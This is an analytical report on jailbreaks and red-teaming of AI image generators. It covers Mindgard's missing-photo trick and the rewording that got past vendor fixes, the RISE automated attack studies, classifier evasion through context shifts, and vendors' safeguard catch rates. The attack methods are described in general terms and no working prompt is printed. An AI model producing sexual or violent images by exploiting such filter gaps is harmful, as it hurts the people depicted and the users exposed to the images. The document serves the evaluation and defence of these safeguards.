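ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove the woman's dress but removed her hijab, apparently because their rules allowed it. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told The Guardian that such edits may not clearly violate platform rules but are still harmful. Of the three tools, only Gemini seems to have had a rule that it failed to apply. A better filter could fix Gemini's failure, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Grok would first have to decide to prohibit removing a hijab, and then make an exception for a woman who wants to see her own photo without one.

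### The photo that was not attached

In the spring of 2026, a joke request for ChatGPT spread on X. Users asked it to restore an attached photo but attached nothing, as The Indian Express explains. ChatGPT invented a picture, often a strange one, when it should have asked for the file.

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, looked into the trend in early May. Its researcher Jim Nightingale found that changing a word or two made ChatGPT generate graphic violence and sexual images of adults, sometimes together, even though the request mentioned neither. The BBC reviewed examples that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model had produced, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*.

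Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the request, but minor changes got around the block. OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it in June, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). OpenAI said it had investigated the trend and added safeguards "against this type of prompt", but the researchers found that small changes still worked. Mindgard wrote in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on July 14, that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

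Gemini also invented pictures when Android Authority tried the missing-photo trick on it. Most were harmless, but the site judged the third too extreme to publish. Mindgard found on June 11 that its altered request also worked on Grok, reported it the next day, and again received an automatic response.

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, called the request "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction", which is true of the joke version but somewhat generous to the altered one. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) indicates that the altered request gave ChatGPT some idea of the kind of picture to produce. The model may have been following that hint, so Mindgard's stronger claim, that the images reveal what each model tends to produce once its restrictions are gone, is doubtful. Mindgard also compares ChatGPT's realistic pictures with Grok's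 more stylized ones, but it uses selected examples and doesn't say how many images it generated.

### Why no word list could have caught it

The joke request contained no word that a list of banned words would include. People type the same words when they want to repair a scratched wedding photo, so a filter that blocked those words would refuse far more families than people playing the trick. If the list instead banned whatever wording Mindgard had added, users could rephrase it, which is roughly what happened after OpenAI's first fix.

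The warning sign was a missing file, which doesn't show up in the text. Software can easily check whether a request that mentions a photo came with one. OpenAI said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image. This is a better remedy than another text classifier because the model would no longer have to invent something. A user could still attach a blank picture, but when Android Authority tried that with Gemini, it correctly returned the same white image.

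A filter applied later in the process might have had more information. If ChatGPT rewrote the request before drawing, as OpenAI's developer tools do, the rewritten prompt may have described the scene openly. ChatGPT titled one of the pictures "Grim crime scene aftermath", so its software could describe the content, either before or after drawing it.

Malwarebytes points out that OpenAI's check of finished images also failed. The images should have been easy to stop, because some were plainly both violent and sexual, and the woman shown didn't exist, so there was no identity or consent to check. One possible reason is that OpenAI's rules allow extreme gore in settings such as news, history and art, and a realistic crime scene can pass for a news photo, though that wouldn't explain the sexual images.

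### Fixes that fit the complaint

The companies repeatedly blocked what someone had reported but left close variants working. Requests that Grok refused in May 2025 worked by December. In January 2026, Grok refused the obvious commands but not the milder ones, and it protected women better than men. Mindgard reported in February that it could lead ChatGPT step by step to nude images and put public figures' faces on them. After OpenAI said it had fixed this, Mindgard changed its prompt and got similar results.

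Companies have good reasons to start with a narrow fix. They can release it in hours, and it refuses few legitimate requests, while a broad block on photo restoration would anger far more people than the flaw harmed. Narrow fixes also stop casual users, who copy a request and give up when it fails. In its January tests, Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualized pictures, although the chatbot still made them on request.

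Social Media Today argues that a complete fix may be impossible because users can ask for the same thing in endless ways. That is a sound argument against blocking phrases, but a much weaker one against checking the pictures themselves, since a request for an undressed woman produces the same kind of picture however it is worded. Musk has blamed "adversarial hacking" for some of Grok's unexpected results, but The Verge's reporters mostly just reworded their requests.

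The pattern is probably less regular than it looks. Reporters have little reason to write about a fix that works, so published cases overrepresent the fixes that failed. Also, if an old wording fails once and a new one works once, the difference may be due to chance. Testers would have to run both wordings many times to be sure.

### What a few attempts can establish

| Test | Tool | Published count | Company's response |
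|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, January 2026 | Grok | One reporter's photo, three countries | Automatic reply, "Legacy media lies" |
| Reuters, January 2026 | Grok | 74 of 98 requests met | The same reply, repeatedly |
| WIRED, June 2026 | Grok.com | Dozens of links among hundreds | No comment, then removal |
| Mindgard, May to July 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok | None | OpenAI added safeguards; xAI sent an automatic reply |
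| The Guardian, October 2026 | Four chatbots | None | All four companies declined to comment |

One successful attempt disproves a claim that a tool can't do something, but failed attempts don't prove it. When X said it had stopped Grok from making an edit for all users, one reporter with one photo could show otherwise. The account that failed to get nude images from Grok showed only that its own prompts didn't work, and it was testing for nudity when most of the complaints concerned bikinis and underwear.

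None of these tests measured how often the filters fail in ordinary use. Even Reuters' 82% comes from requests that reporters wrote to test Grok's limits, so it can't be converted into a share of all Grok edits or of all abusive ones.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes two tests of the same request that gave different results. Mindgard gave Axios the request and a video of it working on Grok the previous weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both results could be genuine. If the request worked one time in 20, for example, someone who tried it ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting only refusals, while someone who tried it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. xAI could also have changed the filter between the tests. Without counts of attempts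 and successes from both sides, it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

Mindgard sells the kind of testing it recommends. In its July post, it begins by asking whether the reader has an AI product going live, says that organizations need independent red-teaming, and ends by offering a free checklist. The company gains from alarming results, and it chooses which pictures to show and when to stop looking. Garraghan told Axios that more testing would find material that would bring the police to the door, but this is a guess because Mindgard hasn't done that testing. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, made the Grok figures sound worse by describing Bouchaud's 53% of images with people in "minimal attire" as "explicit imagery".

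The central finding in the Mindgard case, however, has support from outside the company. The BBC saw the pictures, OpenAI acknowledged the problem and changed its safeguards, and Android Authority independently got a disturbing result from Gemini. Mindgard's claim that the request works on "a variety of other models" has much less support, because it describes results for only one other model, Grok. Mindgard has also kept the request private, which protects the public but prevents other researchers from measuring how often it works.

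## Automated red-teaming of production image tools

Reporters can show that a filter fails, but they rarely make enough attempts to measure how often. Automated red-teaming uses software to write prompts, send them to a tool and score the pictures, so researchers can make thousands of attempts and count all of them. The most careful automated study of commercial image tools is RISE, which the security company White Circle published in September 2026. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the software earlier researchers used to recognize prohibited pictures was often wrong, and that several high success rates fell to nearly zero when a better judge scored the pictures.

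Like Mindgard, White Circle gains from alarming results. Its founder, Denis Shilov, became known in 2024 for a single prompt that got past the safety rules of many AI models, and he built the company to sell protection against such attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the study's method limits exaggeration in one important respect, because counting only the pictures that people confirmed as violations lowered its success rate on DALL-E 3 from 24.4% to 13.3%.

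### Checking the judges against people

The researchers labeled about 1,300 generated pictures as either "no violation or a weak one", "borderline" or "explicit violation". Only explicit violations counted as successful attacks. They then compared their labels with the verdicts of several automatic judges on the same pictures.

The researchers' preferred judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that reads both images and text. It scored each picture from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as a violation. For each kind of prohibited content, the researchers wrote a strict description of what counted, tested it, and revised it when the judge gave harmless pictures high scores. They finalized the descriptions before the main comparisons.

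The nudity test set from DALL-E 3 shows how much the choice of judge matters. It contains 189 pictures, of which people labeled 53 as explicit violations. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Pictures flagged | Correct flags | Violations missed | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53 | 53 | 0 | 28% |
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 49 | 3% |
| InternVL2 | About 120 | 42 | 11 | 63% |
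| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 37 | 16 | 29% |

The success rate for these pictures would be 3% if measured with NudeNet and 63% if measured with InternVL2. Gemini's rate is very close to the human figure, but partly by luck, because its 18 false alarms nearly cancel out its 16 misses. The researchers deliberately included many pictures that Gemini had scored highly, so the 28% is not DALL-E 3's failure rate.

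The other tools gave similar results. Across the four nudity test sets in the main comparison, NudeNet found 5% to 24% of the confirmed violations. (The paper's introduction gives 4% to 8%, which doesn't match its table.) InternVL2 found 79% to 95%, but 65% to 81% of its flags were wrong.

NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, a commercial image service that let far more nudity through. It found 55% of the violations there, and 88% of its flags were correct. The stricter tools' own output checks had probably already removed the obvious cases, leaving the researchers with violations that detection software finds hard to recognize. A simple detector can therefore work well on a permissive generator but be nearly useless for measuring violations on a strictly filtered one.

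Even the calibrated judge depends heavily on its threshold. On a slightly different set of 177 DALL-E 3 pictures, also with 53 violations, Gemini found 77% of the violations at a threshold of 0.7 but only 9% at 0.8. All five of its flags at 0.8 were correct, but raising the threshold that far to avoid false alarms would have put DALL-E 3's violation rate at about 3% instead of 30%.

Some newer models were unusable as judges. Of 582 sexual-content pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to score 242, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly all of them but missed 70% of the violations at the 0.7 threshold. Six judges that did work agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 75% to 84% of the pictures. This makes it less likely that RISE merely found pictures that fool one Google model, though agreement among judges doesn't prove that they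 are right.

### Why earlier success rates collapsed

Earlier studies reported that automated attacks worked well on DALL-E 3, with success rates of 31.33% for a program called RPG-RT and 85.71% for another called FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran versions of these programs and an older one, Curiosity, and scored the results twice, first with each program's own kind of judge and then with the calibrated Gemini judge.

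| Attack program | Tool attacked | Success by its own judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Open generator with a filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | Open generator with a filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL-E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

These programs write prompts, receive a score from a judge for each resulting picture, and adjust themselves to score higher. If the judge mistakes some kind of harmless picture for nudity, the program learns to produce more of them, and its success rate rises without any increase in prohibited images. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it explains how Curiosity could reach 100% on a test in which the better judge found no violations.

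The RPG-RT row exaggerates the fall from 52% to 0.3%, because the first figure is a share of prompts and the second is a share of images. The three violating images could have come from three different prompts, which would make the second figure as high as 3 of 33, or 9%. A drop from 52% to 9% is still large.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also retrained the three programs with the calibrated judge. The share of images that violated the rules rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. A more accurate judge therefore also makes a better attack tool, which complicates the decision to publish one. Curiosity and FGPI made these gains only against a loose filter, and a strict one still stopped them.

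The researchers rebuilt three other published attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt. Against open models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 92% to 100% of tests, close to the published rates, but none of them succeeded against DALL-E 3. The researchers also tried 2,048 prompts released with a fourth attack, DREAM. By Gemini's scoring, 0.8% got past DALL-E 3, and none got past GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0.

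These zeros are weaker evidence against the earlier papers than the rescored results are, because OpenAI may have blocked the old attacks after they were published, and the original rates could have been accurate at the time. The rescoring avoids this problem because both judges looked at output from the same run. The comparison also comes from a rival team that had to rebuild some of the programs from written descriptions. FGPI had no usable public code, and RPG-RT's test prompts were not public, so White Circle substituted its own selection.

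### How often RISE got through

RISE automatically searches through different ways of asking for a picture. One language model proposes general approaches and writes prompts from them, the judge scores the resulting pictures, and the software keeps and revises the approaches that score best. The researchers withhold the approaches, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures.

Each search used 2,500 requests to the tool. The researchers then kept the five best approaches unchanged and used another 1,500 requests on them. Each prompt had three tries and counted as a success if any of them produced a violation. The researchers chose nudity for their main comparison because all the tools prohibit it and people agree about it more often than about the other categories.

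| Tool | Prompts flagged by the judge | Prompts confirmed by people | Requests per confirmed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% | 23 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% | 32 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 92 |

These results come from the second stage, when the software reused approaches that had already worked. During the search stage, the confirmed rates were 5.2% for DALL-E 3, 5.7% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% for GPT-Image-2. Google's tool therefore did slightly worse than DALL-E 3 during the search and better afterwards. The researchers tested Leonardo.ai only in the search stage, where its confirmed rate was 40.1%. All the GPT-Image-2 figures use OpenAI's stricter default filter.

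The rate for a single picture is lower than the rate for a prompt. If the three pictures are independent and each has the same chance p of breaking the rule, then 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.095 for Nano Banana 2, so p is about 3.3%. The same calculation gives 4.7% for DALL-E 3 and 1.1% for GPT-Image-2.

The real figures per picture are probably somewhat higher, because some prompts work repeatedly and others never do. If every successful Nano Banana 2 prompt had produced three prohibited pictures out of three, the rate per picture would also have been 9.5%.

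The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. At three requests per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts. With that many prompts, sampling error alone gives ranges of roughly 11% to 17% for DALL-E 3, 7% to 12% for Nano Banana 2 and 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2. GPT-Image-2's lower rate is therefore probably not due to chance, but the order of the other two is less certain. The true ranges are wider because the prompts for each tool came from only five approaches and so weren't independent.

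The counts may also leave out some violations, because people checked only the pictures that Gemini had scored 0.7 or higher. Gemini missed 30% of the violations in the DALL-E 3 test set. It may miss even more in ordinary output, because low-scoring pictures were rarer in the test set.

RISE also got past the strict filter that had stopped the two retrained programs. With a moderation threshold of 0.05 on an open generator, an average of 4.75% of RISE's prompts succeeded over three runs, as scored by the judge. The tighter threshold still helped a great deal, but the earlier 0% success rates were partly due to weak attacks.

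The process took 4,000 requests per tool. At the 3.9 cents that Yang and colleagues paid for each edit with an older Google model, that would cost $156, plus the cost of running the language model. Shilov told Ars Technica that breaking a leading model's defenses doesn't require a leading model, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). The study supports this, since the model that wrote the prompts is free to download. But setting up such a search takes far more skill than copying a request from a thread on X.

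### Hateful pictures and the limits of agreement

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the same kind of search for four other categories. Hateful or dehumanizing pictures were much easier to get from all three tools than nudity was.

| Category | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 0.24 |
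| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 0.37 |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 0.38 |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 0.34 |

GPT-Image-2 resisted the nudity search best but was about as weak as DALL-E 3 on hate. DALL-E 3 had the highest bypass rates for nudity and hate and by far the lowest for self-injury. Because the ranking changes with the category, a company could truthfully advertise its tool as the safest of the three by citing only the category that favors it.

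The agreement score in the last column corrects for agreement by chance. If P is the share of cases in which two annotators agree and C is the share expected by chance, the score is (P − C)/(1 − C). For example, if two annotators would agree on half the images by chance, a score of 0.24 means they agreed on 62%, and a score of 0.57 means they agreed on about 79%. The scores for the four harder categories come from DALL-E 3 images, each labeled by all three annotators.

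Low agreement is a serious problem for the hate figures because they rest on a small number of human labels. For DALL-E 3, the judge counted 69.9% of the hate prompts as successes. People labeled only a sample of the pictures it flagged, and 47% of that sample were real violations. The researchers multiplied the two percentages to get a success rate of 32.9%. They used the same method for nearly all the figures in the four harder categories.

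The corrected hate figures for Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 depend on one person's labels for 30 flagged pictures from each tool. With samples that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 39% for GPT-Image-2, estimated at 31.0%, and from 15% to 26% for Nano Banana 2, estimated at 21.3%. These ranges overlap, so the study can't establish which tool is worse. A different annotator might also have judged some pictures differently.

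The multiplication probably makes the estimates somewhat too low. The judge's 47% accuracy applies to single pictures, but a prompt succeeds if any of its three pictures is a real violation. A prompt with three flagged pictures has three chances to include a real violation, so fewer than 53% of the flagged prompts should be false alarms.

Outsiders can't easily settle these questions, because White Circle plans to publish its descriptions of nudity, graphic violence and self-injury but not those of hate and suicide, which it considers easier to misuse. The choice is defensible, but readers have to guess what kind of picture counted as hateful. The hate category also covers far more than the drawn slurs that ToxicBench studies, and the study doesn't report slurs separately.

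The broad finding that hateful pictures get through more easily is still believable, because it matches what Leng and colleagues found with hateful stories and what Yang and colleagues found with edits of hateful photos.

### Newer models did worse

White Circle ran its attack again after OpenAI and Google released new image models, and it succeeded more often than it had on the earlier ones. The success rate rose from 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. It rose from 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare.

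The older figures count only violations that people confirmed. EURweb says that White Circle used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, but that doesn't establish that people confirmed each new picture. Unconfirmed rates are higher. The judge alone had flagged 15.8% of prompts for Nano Banana 2 and 5.1% for GPT-Image-2.

| Comparison | Google's tools | OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| If people confirmed the new results | 9.5% to 20.7% | 3.3% to 7.8% |
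| If only the judge scored them | 15.8% to 20.7% | 5.1% to 7.8% |

On the first reading, both rates more than doubled, which is unlikely to be due to chance with about 500 prompts per tool. On the second, Google's rate rose by about a third and OpenAI's by about half, which would be borderline evidence of any change with the same number of prompts. The newer models did no better on either reading, but only the first, which uses the human-confirmed rates, supports the claim that they are far easier to attack.

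White Circle suggested two unproven explanations, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have prioritized new abilities over security. The first explanation fits Leng and colleagues' finding that older open models seemed safer partly because they failed to draw what the prompt described.

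A change in the filters is another possibility. OpenAI says the safeguards for Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. If so, the generator may have changed more than the safeguards. The test can't distinguish between the two changes because it measures only the final output. It also covers only one of the two models OpenAI released in Images 2.5. The other, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, may behave differently, and so may the newer Images 2.6.

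Neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered Ars Technica's questions about the results, according to Watson. White Circle told reporters that it had shared its findings with some AI labs through personal contacts, so at least some developers could try to reproduce the failures. It also said it would publish its attack system's code so that companies could test their own tools. Other people could use the code too, but they would have to run the search themselves.

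An Infobae headline misreported one of these numbers, saying that an attack had made ChatGPT generate nudes "in 13% of cases". The 13% rate was for DALL-E 3, an older model that White Circle attacked through a developer interface. The rate for GPT-Image-2, the more recent OpenAI model in the original study, was about a quarter as high.

### Testing the output check by itself

An attack on a complete tool can't show which barrier failed. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the check on the finished picture separately. The researchers generated 36,000 prohibited pictures and gave them to image classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Depending on the test, the classifiers misjudged between 4.1% and 36%, though this range seems to apply to nude and sexual content rather than the whole collection.

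Many of the failures came from what Xie and colleagues call context shifts. Harmless parts of the picture change, and the classifier no longer recognizes the prohibited content, even though that content stays the same. The classifiers had evidently learned to rely on the typical surroundings of such content as well as the content itself.

This weakens the most obvious remedy for a filter that reads only the prompt, which is to check the finished picture. Software that does so has the right evidence but can still misread it. A miss rate of 36% would be a serious weakness, while 4.1% would make an output check valuable even as the only barrier.

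Tools usually combine barriers, which helps a great deal in ordinary use. Suppose a prompt filter misses 5% of prohibited requests and an output check misses 10% of prohibited pictures. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, only 0.5% of prohibited requests get through. A systematic attacker can do better by keeping the requests that pass the prompt filter and searching among them for pictures that pass the output check. Because this selects for both mistakes, they are no longer unrelated, and multiplying the published miss rates of individual filters doesn't predict how well a tool will withstand an attack like RISE.

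Xie and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite prompts, using the pictures that had fooled the classifiers. The rewriting made evasion up to six times as likely. They report that the chance of getting a prohibited picture from DALL-E 3 rose from 0 to more than 50%, and that the failures carried over to Nano Banana and two video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3.

The 50% rate on DALL-E 3 is about four times RISE's 13.3%. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not retest this method, so nobody has scored both with the same judge. Xie and colleagues may have counted a wider range of content, used a more lenient judge or found a better attack. Other high rates on DALL-E 3 fell sharply when people checked them, so the 50% needs the same human check before anyone relies on it, but the lower scores for other programs aren't evidence that this one is wrong.

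Gemini is one of the models that misjudged pictures in the classifier study, and a Gemini model did the first sorting for RISE. If it has the same weakness there, RISE would have undercounted its successful attacks.

### A fixed set of prompts

Another way to compare tools is to give them all the same prepared prompts, without adapting the wording to each one. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) covers seven models, including two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety test prompts, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 4.5 had a safe rate of 40%, according to the project's web page, *A Safety Report*.

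Those results mean that 48% and 60% of the tests had unsafe outcomes, compared with RISE's 9.5% for Nano Banana 2. An attack designed to break a tool should succeed at least as often as a list of prepared prompts, so the two studies probably count different things. RISE's main figure covers only explicit nudity that people confirmed, while T2ISafety is a general safety benchmark. The category matters a lot within RISE too, where Nano Banana 2's rate for self-injury was 47.0%, about five times its rate for nudity. The two studies also tested different Google models.

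The safe rates are more useful for comparing Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5, because both received the same prompts. The 12-point gap suggests that Google's tool was safer on this test in January, but it is weak evidence of how either tool would respond to someone searching for its weaknesses.

The report's results for chat models measure how a model responds to a picture it receives, so they shouldn't be mixed with these results for image tools. GPT-5.2 had a safe rate of 97.24% in a test that combined pictures with deliberately misleading requests, while Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one part of it. A company whose chatbot answers safely may still have an image generator that draws prohibited pictures.

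Kharlapenko said that safety testing of image generators lacks agreed minimum standards, Infobae reports. The conflicting figures for Google's tools are an example. Until testers agree on which category to test, how to count attempts and how to check the judge, percentages from different studies can't be ranked together.

### Ordinary users and real people's photos

RISE's 9.5% rate for Nano Banana 2 is based entirely on prompts from software that was trying to produce nude images and had already learned from earlier failures. The study has no data on ordinary requests, for which the rate could be thousands of times lower.

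The rate isn't a good estimate for casual abusers either. Infobae describes a July Google study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, in which about a third of people who admitted making nude pictures with AI said they had been experimenting and 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke. Few of them probably ran an automated search. Someone who types a plain request and gives up after one refusal should succeed less often than RISE did, while someone who copies a prompt that already works could succeed far more often.

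The percentage of successful prompts understates the risk from a determined attacker. GPT-Image-2's 3.3% corresponds to about 16 successful prompts in a run of 500, and a person who wants one prohibited picture needs only one of them. The number of requests per confirmed prompt is a better measure of protection in this case. It was 92 for GPT-Image-2 and 23 for DALL-E 3, so an attacker needed about four times as many requests to get past OpenAI's newer tool.

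These tests differ most from the abuse on X in that they don't use a reference photo. RISE tests whether tools will make new pictures from text, so it doesn't measure whether a tool will undress a person in an uploaded photo. EURweb notes that the study documented no victims. Its main category was nudity, whereas most of the sexualized pictures that Bouchaud found on X showed people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, which would not have counted as explicit violations in RISE. A tool could have a low violation rate in RISE and still make the edits that caused most of the complaints about Grok.

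White Circle's published results don't include Grok. They also leave out Midjourney, which has no public interface that would let researchers run controlled tests. Automated red-teaming has therefore produced its best numbers for tools that deliver pictures privately. For Grok, which has the worst public record, the only evidence is counts of its output and tests with a few dozen requests that reporters wrote by hand.

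## What developers and regulators say about the safeguards

A company that runs an image tool can test each safeguard separately, which White Circle and other outsiders can't do. OpenAI publishes some results from these tests in its system cards. Regulators can ask a company questions it has never answered in public, as Canada's privacy regulator did with X and xAI.

### OpenAI's checks, in order

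Suppose a stranger uploads the barista's photo to ChatGPT and asks for a change of clothes. According to OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, the request goes through these checks:

1. A language model decides whether the request breaks OpenAI's policy and refuses it if so. For Images 2.0, OpenAI described this step as the work of classifiers.
2. Image classifiers examine the uploaded photo, and another analysis considers the photo and the prompt together. OpenAI did not list the combined analysis in its card for Images 2.0.
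3. A "safety reasoning model", which handles both text and images, examines everything that goes into the generator and can stop the request.
4. The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The combined analysis matters most for this request, but OpenAI has not published a catch rate for it.

OpenAI also labels the pictures it delivers with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These labels can help show that a picture of the barista is fake, but they don't stop anyone from making it.

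### Catch rates for each check

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts written to produce prohibited pictures. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the violations each check would have caught. The thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

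| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations, according to the grader | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In ordinary mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 violations and the prompt check alone 156. Together they missed 27. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 20 violations would have got past both, so the two checks seem to share a few weaknesses.

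According to OpenAI's own figures, the prompt check missed more than half of the violations in thinking mode. The model itself already responds safely to many prohibited requests in this mode, so the remaining violations probably come from prompts whose wording shows few signs of a problem. The figures support the case against relying on a prompt filter.

All these rates depend on the grader, and OpenAI doesn't report checking the grader's labels against human judgments. If the grader misses the same unsafe images as the safety model, the test counts them as safe and the true miss rate is higher than the reported one.

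### The September results

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system from request to delivery. The card gives the percentage of prompts that ended with the user seeing a prohibited picture, but not the number of prompts tested. The percentages fit a test of about 3,110 prompts, roughly the size of the April test. The second column of the table shows the size of each category, worked out in the same way.

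| Category | Approximate prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 555 | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 265 | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 282 | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 118 | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
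| Other wrongdoing | 245 | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Everything else | 910 | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
| All | 3,110 | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

In the sexual category, the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% appears to be a difference of only three pictures, from four to one. OpenAI says that none of the differences in this table is statistically significant, so Images 2.5 seems to have done about as well as Images 2.0.

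The share of Images 2.0 pictures that were violations missed by both checks also differs between the two cards, at 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or its definition of a violation, and the April test also calculated what the checks would have caught instead of running the whole system. Whatever the reason, a figure from one card can't serve as a baseline for a figure from another.

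The filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts sent to Sunburst, and only 10.4% ended in a safe picture. For hate prompts, the filters blocked 11.9% and 87.7% ended in a safe picture. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on the filters, so a prompt worded to get past them is unlikely to meet much other resistance.

The hate figure is less reliable. White Circle estimated 31.0% for GPT-Image-2, compared with OpenAI's 0.36%. Even allowing for White Circle's adaptive attack, a gap this large probably means the two companies count different pictures as hateful.

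Safeguards can also get weaker without this showing up in tests that use a fixed list. White Circle found it easier to get nudity from Flare than from GPT-Image-2, but on OpenAI's list Flare let through half as many sexual pictures as GPT-Image-2. OpenAI keeps retraining its safety model on the feedback it collects, which should help most against requests similar to those it has already seen.

These figures are for the previous version. OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on November 4, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), and has published a separate card for it.

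### Real people and children

OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people. Its results table does not list these separately. The last category combines compromising pictures of real people with religious satire, attempts to bypass the rules and requests based on images. About 15 of some 910 prompts in that category produced a prohibited picture with Sunburst, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any of the 15 showed a real person.

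OpenAI applies stricter rules to children. It filters sexual content involving minors out of its training data and runs several additional evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but neither card gives their results. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by an OpenAI staff member, explains that the company chose more permissive image rules for adults while keeping tighter limits for people under 18.

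OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company bans anyone who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for such reports. In November 2026 OpenAI added warning screens and 24-hour suspensions for users who ask for such material, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). It still bans accounts that repeatedly break the rules.

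A one-day suspension is milder than an immediate ban, but it may cover people whose requests OpenAI would previously have refused without penalty, such as people who make ambiguous requests. OpenAI has not published figures on whether people who see the warning stop trying.

### What Google and xAI have published

Google also publishes cards for its image models, but they contain no safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, lists the prohibited content, the types of testing and the safety measures, including filtered training data and safety filters. It doesn't report how many prohibited pictures the testers obtained or how many legitimate requests the filters refused.

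The same card rates the model's image quality in 16 categories, with margins of error and comparisons with rival tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for a newer model, follows a similar pattern. Both cards state at the start that they include information on "safety performance". The public safety figures for Google's tools come from outsiders, such as the 52% safe rate for Nano Banana Pro in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*.

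xAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable card for Grok Imagine. The best available description of its safeguards is in its answers to the Canadian regulator.

### The people who read the prompts

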